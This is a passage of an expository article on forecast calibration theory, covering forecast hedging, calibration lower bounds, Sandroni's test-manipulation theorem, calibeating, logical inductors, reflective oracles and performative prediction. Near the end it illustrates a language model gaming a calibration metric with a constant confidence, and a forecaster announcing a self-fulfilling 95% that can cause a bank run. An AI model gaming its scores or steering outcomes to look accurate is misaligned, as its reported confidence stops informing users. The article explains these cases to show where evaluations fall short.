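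Part of the improvement comes from more lenient scoring, because each day counts towards whichever end of the range is closer to the outcome. If the range could be any width, the forecaster could announce "0 to 100%" every day and score perfectly. Gupta and Ramdas argue that a narrow range is almost as useful to most people as a single number. They compare it to the small gap between a bookmaker's prices for buying and selling the same bet. For software that reports its confidence, using a narrow range seems a small sacrifice for giving the same answer every time.

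### The search for the best rate

For ordinary calibration error with single-number forecasts, T^(2/3) remained the best known guarantee for more than two decades. Until 2020, the only known lower bound was √T, which comes from coin flips. If each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, the best forecast is 50% every day, and the number of rainy days in a million will typically differ from 500,000 by about 400.

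The rounding strategy in Hart's proof can reach an error of order T^(2/3). Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, describe a sequence that produces it. For a million days, the sequence has 100 blocks of 10,000 days, with a 1% chance of rain in the first block, 2% in the next, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who states the true chance uses a new forecast in each block, so the gaps between the forecasts and the observed frequencies of rain add up across blocks instead of offsetting each other.

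But a forecaster who said 50.5% every day would have an error of only about √T, because all the random variation would fall into one group. Forecasters can also cancel out old errors. If it has rained too rarely on the 50% days and a rainy spell is certain to come, the forecaster can keep saying 50% until the frequency is right. A forecaster can thus lower its calibration error by stating something it doesn't believe, which never improves its expected Brier score. This makes lower bounds on calibration error hard to prove, since they must also cover dishonest forecasters.

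Qiao and Valiant's adversary counters this in two ways. Once the total error is large enough, it makes every remaining day rainy or every remaining day dry. Constant rain cannot reduce an excess of rain at any forecast, nor can constant dry weather reduce a shortage, so the adversary preserves at least half the total error by choosing the weather that matches the larger type. Before that point, it "sidesteps" by choosing chances of rain that make old errors hard to repair. If it has rained too often on days with a 50% forecast, for instance, the adversary raises the chance of rain to 75%, so that forecasting 50% again would make the excess worse.

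### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant reduced this contest to a simpler game, played on a row of n empty cells. In each round, one player, the pointer, chooses an empty cell. All minuses to the left of that cell and all pluses to its right are removed, and then the other player, the labeler, puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The pointer wants as many signs as possible to remain at the end, and the labeler wants as few as possible.

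Each cell stands for a small range of probabilities. A plus means it has rained too often for the forecasts in that range, and a minus means it has rained too rarely. The pointer acts for the adversary and chooses the chance of rain for the next stretch of days. The labeler acts for the forecaster and chooses the direction of the next error. Suppose there is a minus at 30% and the pointer chooses 60%. The forecaster can now say 30% on some of the coming days, and the extra rain will make up the shortage. Minuses to the left of the chosen cell therefore disappear, and pluses to the right disappear by the same reasoning.

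With seven cells, the pointer can always keep three signs. It starts with cell 4. If the labeler puts a plus there, the pointer moves right to cell 6, because choosing a cell further left would remove the plus. If cell 6 gets a minus, the pointer chooses cell 5, which is right of the plus and left of the minus, so both remain. Each move halves the safe area, so with n cells this strategy keeps only about log₂ n signs, too few for a useful bound. Qiao and Valiant found a strategy that sacrifices some signs to keep many more, which gave a lower bound of order T^0.528.

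Dagan and colleagues showed that whether any forecaster can beat T^(2/3) depends on a version of the game in which the pointer may choose a cell again after its sign is gone. If the pointer could always keep a fixed share of the n cells filled after n rounds, an adversary could force an error close to T^(2/3). If instead the labeler can keep the number of signs down to about n^(1−ε), some forecaster can guarantee an error of about T^(2/3−ε/18).

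Dagan and colleagues then found such a strategy for the labeler. The labeler splits the board into halves, plays a smaller game in each half, and splits those halves the same way. When the pointer moves from the left half to the right, all the minuses on the left disappear. The labeler can then place more minuses on the right, which leaves fewer pluses there. Repeated at every scale, this effect is just enough to bring the exponent below 2/3, although they did not calculate by how much.

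They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an adversary that draws all the outcomes at random from a carefully designed distribution before the first forecast. Even questions written in advance could therefore cause an error of this order for a forecaster whose only information is the earlier answers.

Dagan and colleagues used the minimax theorem to show that a better forecaster exists, but this did not give them an efficient algorithm for it. In July 2026, Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* provided one. The algorithm estimates the chance of rain each day, feeds the estimate into Dagan and colleagues' procedure as if it were the true chance, and adds a correction that keeps the estimates in line with the actual outcomes. "Efficient" means the running time grows as a power of T, roughly T^(7/2). A million forecasts would take about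 10²¹ steps, so forecast hedging is still far more practical.

In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. They simplified the labeler's strategy and reduced the number of games the forecaster has to play in parallel. Their proof also relies on the minimax theorem, so it doesn't provide an efficient algorithm for achieving this exponent. The exponent appears to be the best known as of early December 2026.

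| Source | Type of bound | Exponent | T^exponent for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Lower | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Qiao and Valiant | Lower | 0.528 | about 1,470 |
| Dagan and colleagues | Lower | 0.54389 | about 1,830 |
| Dai and Fishelson | Upper | 0.662942288 | about 9,500 |
| Foster and Vohra | Upper | 2/3 | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out the constant factors in each bound, so it compares growth rates and can't be used to predict actual errors. The new exponent makes little practical difference. The lower bounds matter more, because they show that ordinary calibration is strictly harder than passing a blurred test, where an error of order √T is achievable. With the methods known today, halving the average error takes about eight times as many forecasts, but the best lower bound doesn't rule out a method that needs only 4.6 times as many.

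### Receiving a randomized confidence

Forecasts are normally published before the outcome. This reveals the draw, which is supposed to stay hidden, but does no harm if the outcome can't react to the forecast. If the forecast influences the event, as when it starts a bank run, the outcome depends on the draw and the guarantee no longer applies. In such cases, interval forecasts and fixed rules judged by a blurred test are safer.

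Software can also make the draws predictable by accident. Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can work out the draws in advance, so the forecaster is again effectively a fixed rule.

All of these methods also require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, because otherwise it cannot tell which errors to offset. A language model could use forecast hedging to calibrate its stated confidence only if someone graded each answer before it gave the next one.

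If a forecaster randomizes its confidence, a user who asks the same question twice may hear 30% and then 40%, although the evidence hasn't changed. For someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 35%, the forecaster's random draw would then determine whether they take it. The forecaster can't avoid this by always reporting the average of its possible draws, about 33% in the hedging example, because that would be a fixed rule again. It can use more closely spaced values, so that it draws between 33% and 34%, but then it needs more forecasts before the noise evens out.

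Such small differences rarely matter to someone whose choice is nearly a toss-up. Foster and Hart argue that such people may as well change their behaviour gradually as the forecast changes, in which case a blurred test is all they need. Large errors that users have learned to correct for can cause more trouble. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were uncalibrated for years, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecast amounts. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the company lost money until the buyers stopped making the correction.

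## Why passing a calibration test does not show knowledge

A forecaster who uses forecast hedging becomes calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. A meteorologist who knows the true chance of rain every day is also calibrated, so a calibration test doesn't distinguish between them. Foster and Hart point out that a meteorologist who wanted guaranteed calibration would have to use a procedure like forecast hedging and ignore any knowledge of the weather.

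Economists have asked whether some other test could expose the ignorant forecaster. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) describes their field as "strategic hypothesis testing", in which the forecaster knows the test in advance and may choose its forecasts only to pass.

### Sandroni's theorem

A finite test uses the forecasts and outcomes from a limited number of days to return a pass or a fail. It "passes the truth" with probability 1 − ε if a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes with at least that probability, whatever the true probabilities are. If ε is 5%, such a forecaster fails at most one time in twenty. A forecaster "ignorantly passes" the test if it knows nothing about the weather and still passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes, where the probability comes only from the forecaster's own random draws.

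A one-day test of rain forecasts with ε at 5% may fail a true expert at most 5% of the time. If it failed a forecast of 50% whenever it rained, or whenever it stayed dry, it would fail a true expert at least half the time on days when the real chance of rain was 50%. The test must therefore pass a forecast of 50% whatever happens, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass by saying 50%.

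Testing a forecaster over more days doesn't solve the problem, though it does give the tester more evidence. After twenty rainy days in a row, for example, a test can reasonably fail someone who said 50% every day. But suppose a finite test has probability 1 − ε of passing a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that some randomized method can pass that test without any knowledge of the weather, with the same probability or, in some versions, one as close to it as desired.

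The proof uses the same minimax argument as Hart's proof of calibration. If the forecaster knew the adversary's odds, it could state the true chance of rain each day and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, some randomized method then passes with at least that probability against every adversary. The test is vulnerable because it has to be fair to every possible expert, including one who knows the adversary's odds.

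*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example in which an ignorant forecaster has a simple method for passing. The tester compares the forecaster with a benchmark, such as a fair coin, which gives each of the 1,024 possible ten-day sequences the same probability. The forecaster announces a probability for each sequence and passes if the one that occurs was more probable under its forecast than under the benchmark. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it probability zero, and spreads the probability evenly over the rest. Each of the others then has probability 1/1,023, just above 1/1,024, so the forecaster fails only if the excluded sequence occurs. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, whatever the weather.

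These forecasts contain almost no information. The first is within 0.05 percentage points of 50%, and they settle at exactly 50% as soon as the weather departs from the excluded sequence. But an expert who correctly reports fair-coin probabilities fails the test, because those probabilities only equal the benchmark's.

Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, extend the result to a skeptic who may change tests during the game and use outside information. They don't assume that the weather follows any probability distribution. Because the forecasts succeed whatever happens, Vovk and Shafer suggest calling them "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future".

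### Secret tests

A tester cannot stop an ignorant forecaster from passing by secretly drawing the test by lottery from a hundred different ones. If a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has a 95% chance of passing each test, they have the same chance of passing the one drawn. As Foster and Vohra explain, the theorem therefore applies to the lottery too, and a forecaster who knows its odds can pass without knowing the true probabilities or which test was drawn.

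The forecaster needs to know the odds with which the tester picks a test. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, give a two-day example with very strict tests, which may fail a true expert up to 5/8 of the time. A forecaster who correctly anticipates these odds can pass with probability close to 3/8. But for any random method the forecaster might use, there is a test that it passes with probability at most 2/8 on some sequence of outcomes. Keeping the odds secret can therefore help if the forecaster guesses them wrongly, but a tester can't count on that.

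### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to drop the time limit. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* describes such a test using white and black swans, which works equally well with rain. Before the first day, the forecaster gives the tester a theory that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of rainy and dry days. The tester finds a number n for which the theory gives less than a 5% chance that the first n days are all rainy and a dry day comes later. The theory fails if this happens, so a true theory has less than a 5% chance of failing.

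For a theory that says 50% every day, n can be 5, and for one that says 90%, n can be 29. A forecaster who picks one of these two at random is sure to fail if a dry day follows 29 rainy ones. Any finite list of theories has a largest n, so there is always a sequence on which a forecaster who picks from the list at random is sure to fail.

The test has no fixed day by which it must declare a pass, because even after a long run of rain, a later dry day could still fail the forecaster. It also catches few ignorant forecasters in practice, since in most places the test period would not begin with 29 rainy days. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that other tests share this weakness. If a test passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can avoid failing it for any number of days chosen in advance. For any one probability distribution fixed beforehand, the ignorant forecaster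 can pass on almost all sequences, as measured by that distribution, even with unlimited data.

The tester also needs the whole theory, including its forecasts for weather that never occurred. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that any test an ignorant forecaster cannot pass must use predictions that depend on data not yet observed. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, under a mild technical condition on the test. There is also a philosophical drawback, because only countable additivity guarantees that the number n exists, and some who reply to Belot give up that axiom.

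A second approach limits the forecaster's computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Vohra and Lance Fortnow that treats the outcomes as a code for a large number followed by its factors. If the correct factors appear, any forecaster who gave them a low probability fails. A true expert rarely fails, because factors with a low true probability rarely appear. An ignorant forecaster would have to factor the number to be sure of passing, and computer scientists think a fast method for doing that is unlikely to exist. But ordinary data, such as records of rain, will hardly ever encode a large number and its factors, so this test also seldom fails anyone in practice.

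### Assumptions about the weather

A tester can do much better by ruling out in advance some ways the weather could behave. Suppose everyone knows that rain falls independently each day with the same unknown chance, and the forecaster must state that chance at the start. Pomatto shows that whenever such an assumption makes a reliable test possible, the tester can compare the forecaster with an imaginary Bayesian who knows only the assumption. Here, the Bayesian can follow Laplace's rule. The forecaster passes if it gave the weather that occurred a higher probability than the Bayesian did.

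If it rains on 30 of 100 days, stated chances between about 21% and 40% pass. An expert who knows the true chance is 30% passes about 96% of the time, while someone who picks a number at random passes about 20% of the time. If it rains on 30% of 10,000 days, the passing range narrows to about 28.6% to 31.4%.

The assumption must also exclude averages of the permitted forecasts. In Sandroni's proof, the forecaster replies to the adversary by stating the average of the possibilities, weighted by the adversary's odds, so an ignorant forecaster could pass again if the tester allowed all such averages. Laplace's rule, for example, is such an average over all constant chances. Its forecasts change with the record, so a forecaster who must state one constant chance can't use it. Pomatto's exact condition is that some prior over the permitted distributions produces an average far from every one of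 them.

This avoids the problem, but the result depends on the assumption being true. If rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, the best meteorologist's forecasts violate the assumption, and the tester rejects them without checking them against the weather.

### Comparing forecasters

Comparing two forecasters requires fewer assumptions about the weather. According to Foster and Vohra, if at least one of them knows the true probabilities, a tester can identify an informed one within a fixed time by checking which forecaster gave the actual outcomes a higher probability.

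Another comparison, called cross-calibration, groups days by the pair of forecasts that two forecasters gave. Suppose it rains on alternate days, and one forecaster always says 50% while the other says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones. Each is calibrated when judged alone. But it always rains on the days when the second says 100% and the first says 50%, so the first fails this test.

Neither comparison shows that either forecaster is informed. Two ignorant forecasters can both pass such a test without coordinating. A forecaster that knows its rival's method and the rule for comparing them faces an ordinary test that it knows in advance, so Sandroni's theorem applies again.

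Proper scoring rules have a similar limit. They are good for ranking forecasters, but a Brier score of 0.2 could be excellent for one kind of event and poor for another. To judge a single forecaster by its score, the tester has to know how predictable the events are.

### Calibeating

Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score tests expertise better than calibration alone because it also measures refinement. They then ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. Correcting the labels in hindsight achieves this, but correcting them while forecasts are still coming in is harder because the frequency of rain for each label may change later.

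Their solution is to replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on previous days with the same forecast. They call this "calibeating", because the new forecasts beat the old Brier score by the old calibration score, apart from a small error. If the original forecaster uses N different values, the new Brier score after t days exceeds the old refinement score by at most N(ln t + 1)/t. With 11 values and 10,000 days, this bound is about 0.011. It holds even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the original forecasts.

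Suppose rain falls only on odd days, and an underconfident expert forecasts 75% on odd days and 25% on even ones. The expert's refinement score is zero, and its Brier score is 0.0625. On each of the first two days, the calibeater has no past outcomes for the expert's forecast, so it forecasts 50%. After that it turns every 75% into 100% and every 25% into 0%, and is always right. Its Brier score after 100 days is 0.005. All its skill comes from the expert's sorting of the days, because it has no information of its own about which are odd. A good Brier score therefore shows that the forecasts contain information, which may have come from another forecaster.

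The calibeater may itself be miscalibrated, because its running averages keep changing and may rarely repeat. A randomized version fixes this by running forecast hedging separately on each group of days with the same expert forecast. It is calibrated up to a small rounding error, and its refinement is essentially no worse than the expert's.

The same idea can combine several forecasters by grouping the days according to the combination of forecasts they gave. The combined forecasts are eventually at least as good as each forecaster's corrected ones, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two forecasters with 11 values each produce up to 121 groups, which raises the error bound after 10,000 days to about 0.12. Foster and Hart also give more complex methods with smaller errors.

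Beating a forecaster on the Brier score doesn't guarantee beating them on other proper scores. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that the simple running-average method works for every proper score that changes gradually with the forecast, but not for every bounded proper score. The exception matters to someone who takes an umbrella only above a fixed chance of rain, because their losses jump at that threshold. The randomized version of the method works for such losses too.

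### Reading an AI system's calibration score

A language model can't use forecast hedging on a benchmark without feedback between questions, but it can score well on calibration more simply, by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For example, if its developers know from similar questions that it answers 70% correctly, it can report 70% every time.

Suppose three models each answer the same 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and differ only in the confidence they report:

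| Model | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 750, 10% on 250 | 675 and 25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 100% on 750, 0% on 250 | 675 and 25 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A user who accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence gets 750 answers from B, of which 675 are right, and none from A. C is miscalibrated but just as useful as B to this user. C's developers could correct its confidence labels using a sample of graded answers, but no relabelling would make A's confidence informative.

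A good Brier score for the confidence doesn't show knowledge either. A fourth model that gets only 50 questions right and reports 5% confidence on all of them has a Brier score of 0.0475, better than any of the three. Its answers are nearly always wrong, so it is easy to predict whether they are correct. Evaluators therefore need to look at accuracy as well.

They can also compare each model with a version of itself that always reports its average accuracy. Pomatto lists this kind of comparison with a default predictor among the practical alternatives to a pass-or-fail test. For a model with accuracy a, the constant version's Brier score is a(1 − a). B improves on its constant version by 0.12 and C by 0.11, while A and the fourth model don't improve on theirs.

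## Forecasts about the forecaster itself

A question whose answer depends on the forecast can have the same effect as an adversary. Let S be the sentence "the probability this system gives to S is below 80%". If the system gives S less than 80%, S is true and should have had 100%. If the system gives S 80% or more, S is false and should have had 0%. No exact probability is right, however much the system knows. With a threshold of 50% instead of 80%, this is the rule Dawid's adversary uses.

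If a sentence is true exactly when the system gives it a probability below 80%, every forecast is wrong, but some are closer than others. A forecast of 79.99% makes the sentence true and is about 20 points too low, while a forecast of 80% makes it false and is 80 points too high. A system that faced many such sentences could give just under 80% to four in every five and exactly 80% to the rest. About 80% of the sentences would then be true, so the system would pass a calibration test that groups nearby forecasts together.

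### A market in mathematical sentences

If the system is a computer program, any claim about its output is a mathematical claim, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical claims. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because in logic any statement implies a true one. A coherent forecaster can't give a claim a lower probability than another claim that implies it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A real program needs time to compute the digit and should be unsure until it has done so.

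*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that handles this kind of uncertainty. Each day it sets prices between $0 and $1 for mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a separate program slowly publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything that standard arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

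Traders, which are also computer programs, must not be able to exploit the prices. On each day n, a trader submits an order stating how many shares it would buy or sell at every possible price. It must compute the order in time polynomial in n, and the order must vary continuously with the prices.

A trader's holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false to the sentences that basic logic still allows, given the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. For example, if the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day, its possible loss grows by 50 cents a day until the proof appears. Every share is then worth $1, so the trader can no longer lose money on them, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also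 profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. If the theorems show that at least one of two sentences is true, a trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10.

A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists. Because orders vary continuously with prices, the algorithm can find prices at which a given trader makes no trades, much as a defensive forecaster finds a probability at which the skeptic's stake is zero. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices against this combined trader.

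The prices eventually reflect any pattern that a fast program can profit from. For instance, if no fast program can predict certain far-off digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

### Why the price of a paradox settles at p

Let S_n be the sentence "the market's price for S_n on day n is below p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of S_n tends to p as n grows.

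If p is 80 cents and the price keeps returning to 75 cents or less, a trader can make unlimited profit. S_n is true on those days, so the trader can buy a share for at most 75 cents and hold it until a proof makes it worth $1. By waiting for each proof before buying again, the trader never risks more than 75 cents and gains at least 25 cents each time. If the price keeps returning to 85 cents or more, S_n is false on those days, and a trader can profit by selling shares instead. The price must therefore end up within 5 cents of 80 cents, and the same argument works for any smaller margin.

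Close to 80 cents there still seems to be money to make:

| Price on day n | S_n | Gain from buying a share | Gain from selling a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 80 cents | True | 20 cents | −20 cents |
| 80 cents or just over | False | −80 cents | 80 cents |

A trader that bought in the first case and sold in the second would profit every day. But its order would have to jump at exactly 80 cents, and traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. A permitted trader therefore places nearly the same order on both sides of 80 cents if the price is close enough. If it buys a share every day, it breaks even when 80% of the sentences are true. Traders may make their orders more sensitive to price over time, but the algorithm takes those orders into account when it sets the price, and it can set the price so close to 80 cents that the orders are still nearly the same in both cases.

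The price is still wrong about every sentence. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the price and see whether S_n was true. If 80% of the sentences turn out true, prices near 80 cents have a Brier score of about 0.16, nearly all of it from poor refinement. The logical inductor recovers calibration on these sentences, but its prices barely help users tell the true ones from the false ones.

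### Calibration in the long run

The calibration theorems for logical inductors apply to any list of sentences that a fast program can write out, provided each one can be proved or refuted. A rule then selects some of the sentences, and it may use their prices as long as it depends on them continuously. For example, it might select sentences priced between 70 and 80 cents, giving less weight to those near either end of that range. The total weight must grow without limit.

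By the theorem on **recurring unbiasedness**, the average gap between price and truth (1 for true, 0 for false) over the selected sentences comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if the average converges, it converges to zero. If the selected prices lie between 70 and 80 cents and the frequency of true sentences converges, that frequency therefore converges to a value between 70% and 80%.

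A forecaster can be calibrated infinitely often and still be miscalibrated for long stretches in between. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster is tied to its own far-off digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. But each new cluster makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the frequency of truth is at least 90% after a true cluster and at most about 10% after a false one. The prices look calibrated only when the frequency passes through 50% on its way from one to the other.

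The theorem on **unbiasedness from feedback** shows that, under a stronger condition, these swings disappear and the average gap converges to zero. The selected sentences must be far enough apart for a program to work out whether each one is true before the market has to price the next. Forecast hedging also needs this kind of feedback.

Both theorems are asymptotic, so they don't give the number of sentences the market must assign probabilities to before its average gap falls below, say, five percentage points. Forecast hedging does come with a bound on the gap for any number of forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues call their convergence bounds poor and their algorithm impractical.

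A logical inductor also learns what its own prices are. If a sentence's price is 75 cents today, the market learns to price the claim "today's price of this sentence is between 70 and 80 cents" at nearly $1. The theorem gives no guarantee for prices within a small margin of either boundary, which shrinks over time, and the prices of paradoxical sentences fall inside such a margin. The market also learns to treat its later prices as reliable. Roughly, given that a sentence's future price will be above 70 cents, the market already assigns the sentence a probability of at least 70%. Paradoxes are an exception. If a sentence is true only when its own future price is below 50 cents, the market assigns almost no probability to the sentence being true and its future price being 50 cents or more.

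### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other run into a similar problem. In matching pennies, a program that knows its opponent's code could run that code to see which side of the coin it will show. If the opponent does the same, neither program ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

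Suppose a program M queries an oracle about whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 80%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, M would never output 1, and if it always answered no, M would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. To be consistent, the oracle must answer yes 20% of the time and no 80% of the time. M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 80%, the one case where the oracle may answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle is consistent on all such questions at once.

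*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a reflective oracle to build a forecaster. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian forecasting with a prior that covers every program that might be producing the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In Kusum's version, the prior covers programs that can query the oracle. The forecaster can itself be implemented as such a program, so its prior includes programs that compute its forecasts and then adjust them.

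Kusum proves a calibration result for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Any computable rule, which is necessarily continuous, can assign each forecast p a weight w(p) between 0 and 1. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average gap between outcomes and forecasts converges to zero. For example, if the weights select forecasts between 70% and 80%, the weighted frequency of 1s gets arbitrarily close to that range and stays close. This is stronger than recurring unbiasedness, which allows the average to drift away again. Kusum's forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, while a logical inductor may wait a very long time for a proof.

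The proof imagines a rival that raises each selected forecast slightly, say from 75% to 76.9%. If 1s kept coming up more often than forecast, the rival would give the observed sequence an ever larger probability relative to the forecaster's own. But the rival is in the forecaster's prior, so the forecaster's probability for any sequence is at least some fixed fraction of the rival's. A second rival that lowers the forecasts rules out the opposite bias. The result is

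|weighted average gap| ≤ A/(yW) + y,

where y sets the size of the adjustment and A depends on the length of the rivals' programs. If A were 100, then with y = 0.01 and a total weight of one million, the average gap would be at most 0.02, or two percentage points.

Because the weights are continuous, this is calibration under a blurred test, and Dawid's adversary can still defeat the forecaster on an exact one. Kusum proves that the forecaster can also learn a pattern when an adversary controls part of the sequence. If every second bit repeats the one before it and the adversary chooses the others, the forecaster's probability for each repeated bit tends to 100%. Earlier work had shown that the original form of Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern.

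No computer can run the forecaster exactly. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the chance that the oracle answers yes to a given question. We could then write a program N that calculates this chance for the question "does N output 1 with probability greater than 50%?" and outputs 0 if the result is above one half and 1 otherwise. N uses no randomness, so the oracle's answer must be certain. If the answer is yes, N outputs 0, and if it is no, N outputs 1. The answer is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. The oracle itself is consistent only because programs have to ask it for an answer and can't calculate the chance of each answer.

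Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a similar argument shows that reflective oracles are uncomputable. They also prove that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to one of these oracles. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the precision at any point is unknown, so a user could never tell when the guesses had become good enough to rely on.

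### Forecasts that change events

Ordinary events, such as bank runs, can also depend on forecasts. A warning of heavy traffic may keep drivers at home. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg and Modigliani asked in 1954 when a public forecast can come true even though it influences the outcome. If f(p) is the chance of the event after the forecaster announces probability p, the forecast is self-consistent when f(p) = p.

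If f is continuous, there is always a self-consistent forecast. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0, because a probability can't be negative, and ends on or below it at p = 1. An unbroken line between the two must touch the diagonal somewhere. If f jumps, it may skip over the diagonal:

| Chance of the event after announcing p | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1 − p | 50% |
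| 90% if p is below 50%, otherwise 20% | None |
| 20% if p is below 50%, otherwise 95% | 20% and 95% |

The first row could describe a traffic warning that drivers heed in proportion to its strength. The forecaster won't reach 50% by announcing whatever frequency followed its last forecast, because a forecast of 30% leads to a frequency of 70%, and a forecast of 70% leads to one of 30%. Moving halfway from the last forecast to the observed frequency each time would work.

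In the second row, all drivers react at the same threshold. Announcing a randomly drawn forecast doesn't help, because drivers react to the number they hear. But if their thresholds varied a little, so that the chance of a jam fell in a straight line from 90% to 20% as the forecast rose from 45% to 55%, a forecast of about 50.6% would be self-consistent. The public's reaction has to be continuous here, just as the traders' orders had to be for the paradoxical sentences.

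Some forecasts shift the outcome's probability less sharply. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a confident forecast keeps some of the favourite's supporters at home. In that model, a candidate's chance of winning drops from 80% to about 69% if the forecaster announces 80%. A forecast of about 73% would be self-consistent, because the candidate's chance after the announcement would also be about 73%.

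### Good scores and bad outcomes

A forecaster may have no incentive to announce the self-consistent forecast. The same paper describes events that drift towards the forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance if nobody forecasts it, and an announcement moves the chance halfway to the number announced. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Announcing 100% raises the chance to 80% and gives the best available score, 0.20, although the forecast is 20 points too high. The Brier score rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect events, but here the forecaster can also improve its score by making the event more predictable.

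*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are response functions for which the forecast with the best expected score is not self-consistent. These include functions that dampen the forecast's influence and have only one self-consistent forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not self-consistent. For the Brier score, a small increase in a self-consistent forecast p changes the expected score at the rate f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The forecaster can therefore gain by moving away from p unless the slope is zero or p is 50%.

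Machine learning has a similar problem when a model's predictions change the data it will face. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces. Such a model exists if the loss is continuous and convex and the set of possible models is closed and bounded. But a stable model need not have the lowest loss once its effect on the data is included. In one of the paper's examples, that overall loss is concave, so it is lowest at one end of the permitted range. The same is true of the drifting event if announcing a forecast moves the event's chance more than halfway toward that forecast. The best-scoring forecast is then always 0% or 100%.

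A self-consistent forecast can still be a bad one to announce. The third row of the table could describe a bank that has a 20% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic. Both forecasts are calibrated, because announcing either one makes it true, so a calibration test gives no reason to prefer the one that avoids the run. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. A forecaster that minimised only its expected score would therefore announce 95% and probably bring down the bank.

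## Calibration for groups and for single questions

Even when forecasts have no effect on events, calibration only requires them to be right on average. Suppose a chatbot reports 90% confidence in many answers, four-fifths of them about geography and the rest about medicine. If 98% of the geography answers and 58% of the medical ones are right, the chatbot is calibrated, because 90% of the answers are right overall. But someone who asks whether two drugs are safe to take together should trust the answer much less than the stated 90% suggests. They need a confidence that is right for medical questions, or ideally for the exact question they asked.

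### Why guarantees stop short of a single case

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) examines the same goal using the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor gives a range, such as 10–15 mmHg, and wants it to contain the real result 95% of the time.

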